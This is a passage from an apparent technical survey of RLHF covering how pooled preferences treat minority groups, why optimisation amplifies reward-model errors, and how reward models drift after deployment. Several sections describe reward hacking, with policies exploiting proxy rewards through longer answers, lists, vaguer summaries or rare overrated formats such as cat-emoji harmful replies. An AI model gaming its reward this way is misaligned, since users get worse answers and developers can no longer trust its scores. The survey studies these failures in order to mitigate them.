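This result supports collecting comparisons on responses from the model being trained, as Bai and colleagues did in weekly rounds. A developer who trains a small model on a public dataset of stronger models' responses takes on more of this risk. Disagreement alone therefore seems to do limited damage to average utility, and a good part of the danger comes from the developer's choice of which responses to compare.

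### Does the majority at least get its way?

Sometimes there is no majority ranking to follow. Suppose three people rank three responses like this:

- Person 1: A, then B, then C
- Person 2: B, then C, then A
- Person 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three people prefer response A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair, although the actual split is 67 to 33. The policy then keeps the starting model's odds among the three responses. This failure is fairly harmless because the responses have equal support.

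If three people each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, form such a cycle. For a large population with random rankings, the figure is about 8.8%. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so about ten of those sets would form cycles on average, and a single ranking would almost never satisfy every majority. Random rankings exaggerate the problem, because most people prefer a true answer to a false one and a polite one to a rude one, and such shared preferences make cycles less likely. A cycle among poor responses also does no harm if another response beats them all.

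The colour example from the previous section is a more serious problem, because a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours and the fitted reward still puts red first. One defence of RLHF is that most datasets have only one label for each pair, so the "majority" on a pair is that label. If annotators label every pair in a set of responses once, the fitted scores rank the responses by how many comparisons they won. A response that wins all its comparisons therefore comes first, and RLHF overrules a majority in such data only if the labels form a cycle.

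This is correct, but it is a claim about the recorded labels. We can test how far it extends to people by drawing one label for each pair of colours, picking one of the five people at random each time. Red beats green every time, and blue beats each of the other two with a probability of 60%. Red wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, slightly more often than blue, which wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time. The remaining 24% of draws form a cycle. If the same person labels all three pairs, blue comes first 60% of the time.

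A neural network is also unlikely to treat each pair separately. If each of a thousand similar prompts has one label, the network learns from the overall shares, and the fit returns to the Borda ranking with red on top. So the defence holds for a model that memorises individual labels, which developers don't want a reward model to do.

### What a minority loses

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides the population into a finite number of groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward. If group u supplies a share η(u) of the labels, the pooled labels follow the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by these shares.

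The alignment gap for group u is the difference between two scores, both measured by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. One is the score of the policy that suits the group best, and the other is the score of the policy trained on everyone's labels. Their impossibility theorem gives a lower bound:

alignment gap for u ≥ K · ε · (1 − η(u)) / β²

K collects constants that depend on the features of the responses and the class of policies. The number ε measures how unusual the group is. To calculate it, pick another group j, take the distance between the preferences of u and j, and subtract the largest distance between j and any group other than u. Distance is the total variation between two sets of choice probabilities. On a single pair, it is just the difference between the shares choosing A, so groups that choose A 90% and 20% of the time are 0.7 apart. (The proof sketch bounds the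 gap by the square of the error in the reward, which would suggest squaring ε and 1 − η(u) too, but the theorem states them unsquared.)

The gap grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The theorem assumes that each group's reward is linear in a shared set of bounded features. It guarantees a gap only when ε is positive, which is always the case with two groups that disagree but not always with more. If three groups all differ from each other by the same amount, ε is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee a gap, even though a pooled reward may suit none of them.

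"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The theorem shows that when two groups want opposite things, one model can't give both their ideal policy, however developers train it. It leaves open whether a fairer single policy exists.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with a positive tone, and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The minority's loss was avoidable, because a review can be both positive and short, and the majority was indifferent to length.

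For a larger test, the researchers used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes. They varied the ratio between the groups and measured how often a single reward model ranked each group's pairs correctly. The last column in the table is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

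| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy on the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the reward model misranks more than half of the minority's pairs. A developer who tested it on held-out labels from the same mix would still see 68.9% accuracy, about the same as with equal groups, and would find the failure only by testing each group separately.

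The policies followed the same pattern. On 50 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original Tulu2-7B according to each group's preferences. With a 10:1 ratio, the trained model's win rate in three pairs of groups was 54–56% for the majority and 45–46% for the minority. A rate below 50% would mean that training left the minority worse off, but with 50 prompts, 45% is well within sampling error of 50%. The three results are consistent but not conclusive, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the outcome.

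### Protecting the worst-off group

The remedy proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues starts by sorting annotators into groups without being told who belongs where. The method fits several reward models, assigns each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models to their assigned people, and repeats. In the Tulu experiments, this sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the score of the group that currently does worst:

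maximise over policies: (lowest reward of any group) − β · KL penalty

The resulting policies had win rates of 55–58% for one group and 56–60% for the other, compared with 45% for minorities under ordinary RLHF. Part of that improvement probably comes from the data, since the sorting method seems to have learned from equal numbers of each group. The fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups, which the method beat by about 1 to 2 points for the first group and 2 to 8 for the second.

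A developer who uses this approach also has to decide which group is worst off. People's choices alone can't determine that because, as in Shirali and colleagues' argument for weighted sums, they don't reveal the zero point of a group's scores. The developer must set a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

Another way to protect groups is to give them different policies. Suppose half of users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any single policy gives an average value of 0.5, so its distortion is exactly 1 even though users get only half the possible value. If each user's group is known, a model can give everyone the full value.

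*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called GLHF. The developer lists the groups in advance, and a user can belong to several at once, such as women, parents and coffee experts. The method keeps a distribution over responses for each group and serves each user a weighted mix of their groups' distributions. After each comparison, it moves those distributions towards the winning response and gives more weight to the groups whose distributions did well.

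Training continues until, within every group, no fixed policy would win many more comparisons than it loses. The inequality used for Nash learning then applies to each group separately. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, every group gets the distortion limit that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so small groups take longest to protect. The number of groups matters much less because it affects the error only through a logarithm. A group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows.

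The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They treated the ratings as utilities, generated one comparison per person from them, and measured the results on people left out of training. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and five groups defined by age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. A KL limit kept every policy close to serving the coffees at random, so none could serve the same coffee more than about 73% of the time. In a parallel study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of sixteen personas.

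| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group got about 78% of its achievable utility from Nash learning and 89% from coffees served at random. Both methods that trained one policy for everyone raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Unlike most results in this area, this one measures harm to groups using real people's ratings. It also concerns Nash learning, the method with the best possible guarantee on average. Random choice did badly in the other study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

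The study's design limits how far these numbers generalise. The researchers simulated the comparisons from ratings, and they looked at about a tenth of the ratings before choosing the groups. They deliberately included groups that differ from the average, so 1.28 isn't a typical figure. The main runs also assumed that people always choose the item they rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite s, for which the theory guarantees nothing. At s = 4 the theory guarantees a distortion of at most 2.07 in the long run, and the observed worst-group figures for coffee were 1.09 with groups and 1.27 for Nash learning. With noisier choices (s of 1 or less), a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse on coffee than random choice.

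### Which people pay?

Grouping people can also hide losses, because two people of the same age and sex may want opposite things. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates how much each annotator gains or loses.

They assume that every person's utility is linear in a shared set of features of the response, and that a policy picks between two responses with the probability that the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts. Let α be the difference between the features of the two responses to a question. The policy's effect on everyone can then be summarised in one vector:

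impact = average over questions of α · (probability of giving the first response − ½)

Multiplying this vector by a person's feature weights gives that person's gain over a coin flip between the two responses. A negative gain means the coin flip would have served that person better.

When the questions in use follow the same distribution as those in training, pooled RLHF has the same overall impact as a lottery that picks a random annotator for each question and gives the response that annotator would choose. The two may differ on individual questions, but these errors can cancel across questions, much as they did across the three colours.

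The lottery shows clearly that power over the model depends on who labels the data. If the roughly 20 people behind most of Anthropic's early labels had spread them evenly over the questions, they would in effect have decided four questions in five. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that nobody can benefit by labelling dishonestly if people always pick the response they value more. But like the Borda ranking, the lottery can go wrong when a few people care intensely and a large majority cares slightly in the other direction. It can then lose almost all the achievable welfare.

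The equivalence holds when the policy reproduces the predicted split, as it does at β = 1 with equal starting probabilities. A smaller β moves the policy from a lottery towards always giving the majority's answer. In the wine-stain example, suppose everyone values their preferred answer 1 unit above the other. At β = 1 the policy gives the short answer 70% of the time, so compared with a coin flip, each person in the majority gains 0.2 units and each person in the minority loses 0.2. At β = 0.1 the gain and the loss are both 0.5. The average gain across both groups rises from 0.08 to 0.20, a factor of 2.5, and the minority's loss rises by the same factor.

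To find out whether real annotators lose in this way, researchers need to know what the same people think of many responses. Several well-known datasets record disagreement but can't be used to measure these losses. PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, but each prompt has only one annotator, so researchers can't compare different people's ratings of the same responses to measure what they would lose from a compromise. Tests that train a reward model on one dataset and score it on another, such as Pukdee and colleagues' comparison of four datasets, have a similar limit. A low score shows that the two sets of labels differ, but not why they differ or who, if anyone, gets a worse assistant.

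Community Alignment is more useful because it identifies annotators and has many people per prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues described its responses with 15 features and estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices. They calculated each person's gain under several policies. Gains varied widely under pooled RLHF, and some people did worse than with a coin flip. The same was true of the policy that maximises average utility, so replacing pooled RLHF's Borda ranking with a better average would not have protected everyone.

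These losses are modelled, since nobody asked the annotators whether the resulting assistant served them badly. The researchers don't claim that 15 features are enough to capture what people want, and errors in the estimated preferences could make an unharmed person look harmed. The results also depend on the subject. In data on allocating kidneys and donated food, people's preferences mostly pointed in the same direction and differed in strength, while in Community Alignment and a set of trolley problems, people wanted opposite things.

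Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated how much average utility falls when a developer protects the people who lose. The developer can set a floor for each person's gain and maximise average utility subject to it, which is the same as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In Community Alignment, raising the floor towards the coin-flip level removed the worst losses but lowered the average more and more. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose wishes conflicted so sharply with everyone else's that satisfying them made the assistant noticeably worse for the rest.

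## Why does optimising the policy enlarge the reward model's errors?

A reward model makes some errors even if its labels are clean and everyone agrees, because it has to generalise from a limited sample of responses. Across randomly chosen responses, overrating and underrating roughly balance out. Optimisation upsets this balance because it trains the policy to write responses that score well, and a response can score well either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As training goes on, overrated responses make up a growing share of what the policy writes.

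### Choosing the best of a hundred

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring response of 100 then scores about 3.5 above the average, of which about 1.8 comes from better quality and the rest from error.

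Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If quality and error both average zero:

expected quality = score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

Here V is the variance. With equal variances, half of any score is error, however high the score.

This imaginary reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, which is within the range that Pukdee and colleagues measured for real ones. More optimisation keeps improving the chosen response, even as the gap between score and quality widens. The winner among 1,000 responses scores 4.6, and its quality is 2.3 above average.

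That changes if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose another reward model scores almost every response exactly right, but one in a thousand contains some phrase or format that adds 10 points to its score without making it better.

| Responses to choose from | Quality gain, normal errors | Quality gain, rare large errors |
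|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The reward model with rare large errors ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly. But among 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the flaw it overrates, and a flawed response then gets the highest score even if it is mediocre. With that many responses to choose from, the reward model that is right 75% of the time gives better results.

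With other heavy-tailed errors, the gain can disappear. If the probability of an error falls only as a power of its size, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 98. A response with a score of 100 could then have a quality of 0 and an error of 100, or a quality of 2 and an error of 98, and the score barely changes the odds between them. As scores rise, the average quality of the top-scoring responses therefore falls back towards the average of all responses.

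### The curves from 2022

Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of judgments. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

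The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constant a reflects how quickly the policy improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

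The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted later results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute a and b to different kinds of error. Errors like those in the normal example slow the improvement, which lowers a. They think the eventual fall, governed by b, happens mainly because the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was fitted on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. The team had seen this in other experiments.

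Larger proxies had a smaller b. More data helped too, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones clearly helped. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but didn't give a better gold score at a given distance from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

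The curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score changes less regularly on a single prompt. Among ten responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a good gold score. Among 100 responses, the proxy's top choice was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a negative gold score. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge.

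These experiments used models that are now very old. They also used the gold model in place of people, so they leave out any gap between the labels and what people actually want, such as one caused by annotators' shared bias towards long answers. Gao and colleagues call this the design's main limitation.

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured true quality by GPT-4-judged win rates. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but didn't remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

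### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who also developed the sign estimator, propose one. In their model the quality of responses is normally distributed, and the average gain from optimisation is at most:

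σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits, one from the KL divergence and one from the data. A policy within a KL divergence of K from its starting model can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels contain no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of those 2pM responses, and the best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above average.

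Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable procedure comes within a constant factor of this ceiling. They conclude that K should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

More data therefore raises the limit on KL divergence very little. Each doubling of the data adds only about 0.7 units. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37%.

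Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxies, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and M for only 57%. But ln M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so these data can't determine the exact formula. With the larger proxies and clean labels, statistical tests did favour the square root.

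The same pattern appeared, with a slightly worse fit, when noise made 33.6% of the labels differ from the clean ones. This noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it mostly affected pairs of answers with similar scores. The test doesn't show what happens when errors favour one type of answer.

The experiment used no human labels, and it selected or reweighted a fixed set of responses without training a policy. The theory also assumes a nearly ideal reward model, which gives an average score to any response the data don't cover. Gains then level off once K passes the limit set by the data. A real reward model may give some of these responses very high scores, which can turn the gains into losses.

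### Why a low average error guarantees so little

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) examines when a small error on the training data guarantees a good policy. One of its authors, Lukas, explains the results in a post on the forum LessWrong. The error is the average gap between the fitted reward and the true reward on the training distribution, as a share of the true reward's range. Regret measures how much value the policy loses, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A training distribution counts as safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

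The paper proves that a training distribution is unsafe if the responses of some bad policy, one with regret of at least L, make up less than a share ε of it. To construct a reward model that fails, the proof takes the true reward and changes only the scores of the bad policy's responses, raising each to the highest possible value. This affects less than a share ε of the data, and no score changes by more than the full range, so the average error stays below ε even though the bad policy now gets the highest possible reward.

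Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. The training data may contain many ordinary harmful answers with low scores, but few or none with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could give the emoji answers a high score while barely increasing its average error, and the policy could learn to write them.

Collecting more varied data doesn't necessarily solve this. If the allowed error is ε and there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose responses don't overlap, no training distribution is safe. With an allowed error of 1%, a hundred different styles of harmful answer are enough, because at least one of them must make up no more than 1% of the data.

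If every possible response has some probability in the training distribution, a small enough average error guarantees that the distribution is safe. For a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, the error must be below roughly L times the probability of the rarest combination of prompt and response. If that probability is one in a billion and L is 10%, the error must be below one in ten billion. Any particular long response is far less likely than one in a billion, so nobody could meet this condition in practice.

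A more useful bound covers only the responses that the trained policy writes. If the policy never writes a response more than C times as often as it appears in the training distribution, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most C · ε.

A KL penalty can give such a C. Suppose the training responses came from the starting model and all scores lie within a range of width B. The formula for the KL-penalised policy then implies that no response becomes more than C = exp(B/β) times as likely as before. If β equals B, C is about 2.7 and the guarantee is useful. If β is a tenth of B, C is about 22,000, which makes the guarantee useless even for an error of 0.1%.

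This argument fails if scores have no upper limit. The *Perils* paper proves that standard RLHF with a KL penalty is still unsafe if, for every prompt, the starting model assigns a low enough probability to some bad response. Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends on choice probabilities, an enormous score for a very rare response hardly changes the loss, but a large enough score outweighs any fixed KL penalty. Clipping extreme scores, as in the analysis by Oko and colleagues, prevents this particular failure.

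The theorem concerns the worst case, so a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if ordinary training would never produce that model. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he leaves open how many real failures the theorem explains. He calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, which seems about right. The results mean that accuracy on held-out data can't prove a policy safe, but they don't show that a typical policy will fail.

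### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fitted each copy to the same preference data five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out labels. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

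Reward models with different pretraining gave each other's top picks clearly lower scores than the model that picked them did, and this gap remained at every model size. Their different picks were therefore not just ties between equally good responses. Reward models with the same pretraining scored each other's picks higher, so they were less useful as a check. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was small.

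If a reward model's score reflects quality, rewording a response without changing its meaning should leave the score about the same. Reward models' scores change under such edits in the benchmark reWordBench, so a policy optimised against one of these models could learn to use whichever wording scores best.

### What ensembles can and can't fix

If different reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. In the normal example, choosing the best of 100 responses with one reward model gives a gain of 1.8. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 2.3. But if half of the error variance is common to all five, the gain is only 2.0, and adding more models can't raise it much further.

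The results in *Helping or Herding?* are consistent with this explanation. A reward model larger than those being tested judged the responses. For Reddit summaries, responses chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining and 90% for five with different pretraining. Reinforcement learning against a single reward model often took the policy past the point where the judge's scores began to fall. With ensembles that had different pretraining, this happened only at the smallest size.

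The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, which probably made the results look better than they were. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different language model as the judge, they found more overoptimisation.

Every member of the ensemble also shared several errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Training on summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

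Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models detect uncertainty well near the training data but not far from it. Once the policy moves far enough from that data, all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Biased labels would have a similar effect, because models fitted to the same labels tend to learn the same bias. For the same reason, an ensemble can't help a minority whose preferences are outnumbered in the pooled labels.

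### Lowering the score when reward models disagree

Developers can also measure how much an ensemble's members disagree about a response and lower its score when they disagree more. Coste and colleagues introduced three ways to combine the members' scores, which were to take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. In tests with 25% label noise, they found that the last two reduced overoptimisation. Their labels were synthetic, however, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels, were less optimistic that ensembles can eliminate the problem.

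*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules from one formula:

pessimistic score = −β · ln(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the scores r that the ensemble's members give a response. In the derivation, an imagined opponent shifts weight towards the members with the lowest scores, but each unit of KL divergence this causes adds β to the weighted average score. The formula gives the lowest total that the opponent can reach.

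The result is the ordinary average if β is very large, because the penalty for shifting weight is too high, and the lowest score if β is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. β then fixes how strongly disagreement is penalised, so the developer no longer has to choose this. The paper uses the same β in the KL penalty only for simplicity, and a developer could choose the two values separately.

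Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it −1. The average is 0.6. The pessimistic score is 0.18 with β = 1, and −0.84 with β = 0.1. The variance rule works reasonably well at β = 1, where it gives 0.28, but at β = 0.1 it gives −2.6, far below any of the ten scores. The paper warns about this problem at small values of β.

The same paper also gives a Bayesian derivation of a nearly identical formula with the signs reversed, so that disagreement raises the score. Pessimism is therefore not the only mathematically sound way to treat uncertainty, but it is preferable in practice because optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that some reward model overrates.

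Pessimism lowers a score only when the reward models disagree. If all ten models give a needlessly long list a score of 1, its pessimistic score is also 1, whatever the value of β. Pessimism therefore can't correct a mistake that all the models learned from the labels, so the methods for correcting labels are still needed.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain, as Bai and colleagues did. If the policy has started to write something the reward model overrates, the new comparisons will include it.

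Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting optimisation into rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds instead of one, the final gold score is higher by b · d · ln k. Each extra round adds less. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, and going from three to four adds 0.29 · b · d. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that distances add up.

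In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the procedure over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the annotators, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the main proxy reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as the policy restarted from the original model each time. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

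Fitting the reward model to the pooled data from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, but fresh responses also help in themselves, since versions that kept the dataset the same size as in the first round also avoided the collapse. Averaging the scores of the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, although ensembles became more competitive when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

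The results also depend on which policy each round starts from. In Gao and colleagues' estimate, each round continues from the policy the previous round produced, which Wolf and colleagues found to be the least reliable option. Once a policy had overoptimised, new reward models usually failed to correct it, and the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady improvement but couldn't recover the worst runs. Restarting from the original model was the most robust option, though it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds.

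In these experiments, the gold model's preferences were the same in every round, so the oldest comparisons were as valid as the newest, which favours pooling. If people's preferences change between rounds, including old comparisons still trains the reward model on a wider range of responses, but some of the old labels will be out of date.

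## How well does a reward model hold up after deployment?

Developers fit a reward model to comparisons that are often weeks or months old by the time the policy reaches the public. After that, users ask new questions, newer models write the responses, and people's preferences may change. If developers keep using the reward model to train the next policy or to compare releases, they need to know how accurate it is under these new conditions.

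### New prompts, new responses and new preferences

When the prompts or responses change, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, but the old labels are still correct. Preference drift, by contrast, makes the old labels wrong. Both can lower accuracy on fresh comparisons, so a developer who tracks only that accuracy can't tell which has happened. To find out, the developer has to collect labels with only the prompts, the responses or the preferences changed at a time.

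| Change | Wine-stain example | Fresh labels that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | People ask about silk instead of carpet | New prompts, with responses from the old model |
| New responses | A newer model answers with a numbered list | Old prompts, with responses from the newer model |
| Preference drift | People who wanted three sentences now want a full page | Old prompts with their old responses |

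The annotators' instructions also have to stay the same, because new guidelines can change the labels even if nobody's taste has changed.

Relabelling old pairs is the only direct test for drift, and it needs a baseline. In the small test described earlier, people repeated their choice only 68% of the time after three days, so a 68% repeat rate after a year would be no sign of drift. A developer could have people relabel 500 pairs after a few days and another 500 after a year. A fall of about six points in the repeat rate would be distinguishable from sampling error. Because people contradict themselves so often anyway, a fall of that size would mean about one preference in six had reversed. Detecting smaller changes would take more pairs, or several labels per pair.

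When a reward model becomes less accurate after deployment, what the developer should do with the old data depends on the cause. If only the prompts or responses have changed, the developer can add new labels to the old ones and refit. If preferences have changed, the old labels pull the reward model towards what people used to want, so the developer has to drop them or give them less weight.

### Meta's reward models, batch by batch

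*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta dealt with changing conditions in a commercial product that lets Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger users create AI characters and chat with them. The team built 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, they sampled recent conversations, asked trained annotators to compare responses, refitted the reward model and trained a new policy. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

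Annotators picked the more engaging response, and the team judged each release by how often users were active (breadth) and how much active users engaged (depth). A reward model that holds up in this setting still predicts which response annotators find more engaging, but that response may not be the most accurate or useful.

In static chats, annotators judged responses at the end of an existing conversation. In interactive chats, they talked to the character themselves and judged its responses after each turn. The table shows how often successive reward models matched the labels on static chats. Each model was trained on all the data up to and including the batch named in the first column.

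| Latest training batch | September 2024 labels | October labels | November labels | December labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

By the October batch, the September reward model had lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance. On interactive chats its accuracy fell further, from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three. Retraining restored accuracy on each new batch without lowering it on the old ones. The December reward model scored 63–67% on all four interactive batches.

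### Did people change their minds?

The September reward model clearly failed to transfer, but probably not because preferences reversed. If the model could still judge the new text as well as the old, and only preferences had changed, about a third of them would have had to reverse in the 25 days between the two batches to lower accuracy from 72.5% to 57.2%.

The old and new labels would then contradict each other on similar pairs. A reward model that isn't given the date of each label can't fit both, so training on the October labels should have made it less accurate on the September ones. Instead, the December model fits both batches slightly better than the September model fitted its own. The timing is also evidence against steady drift, which would lower accuracy a little more with each batch. The September model's accuracy fell at once and then stayed about the same for the next two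 batches.

New conversations and new responses are a more likely cause. The team drew conversations from recent traffic, released new versions and added features such as image generation. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preference patterns. The accuracy figures can't separate the effects of new prompts and new responses because both changed together.

Preferences may still have changed even if a reward model stays accurate on old batches, because a large model might recognise each batch from the style of its responses and apply a different rule to it. Nie and colleagues don't state whether they kept the test pairs from each batch out of training. If they trained on those pairs, the accuracy on familiar batches is too high, and the fall on new ones looks worse than it was.

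The labels also came from annotators whose guidelines the team deliberately kept almost constant. Nie and colleagues say this let them combine old and new batches, but it also means the labels could stay consistent while the tastes of Meta's users changed.

More varied data may have improved transfer. The November reward model had trained on more batches than its predecessors and scored 61.9% on the next static batch, compared with 57.2% and 55.7% for the two before it. On interactive chats, the corresponding figures were 54.6%, 50.3% and 51.0%. But this compares only three models, and the December batch may have been easier to predict.

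### Old conversations are out-of-date prompts

A chatbot's prompt includes the conversation so far, and an earlier version of the model wrote half of it. Each release therefore changes the prompts the next one receives.

Nie and colleagues measured how much using old prompts hurts performance by training the same starting model twice, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. In a test with live users, the model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. The difference in depth is large for this project, whose best release improved depth by 19.4%.

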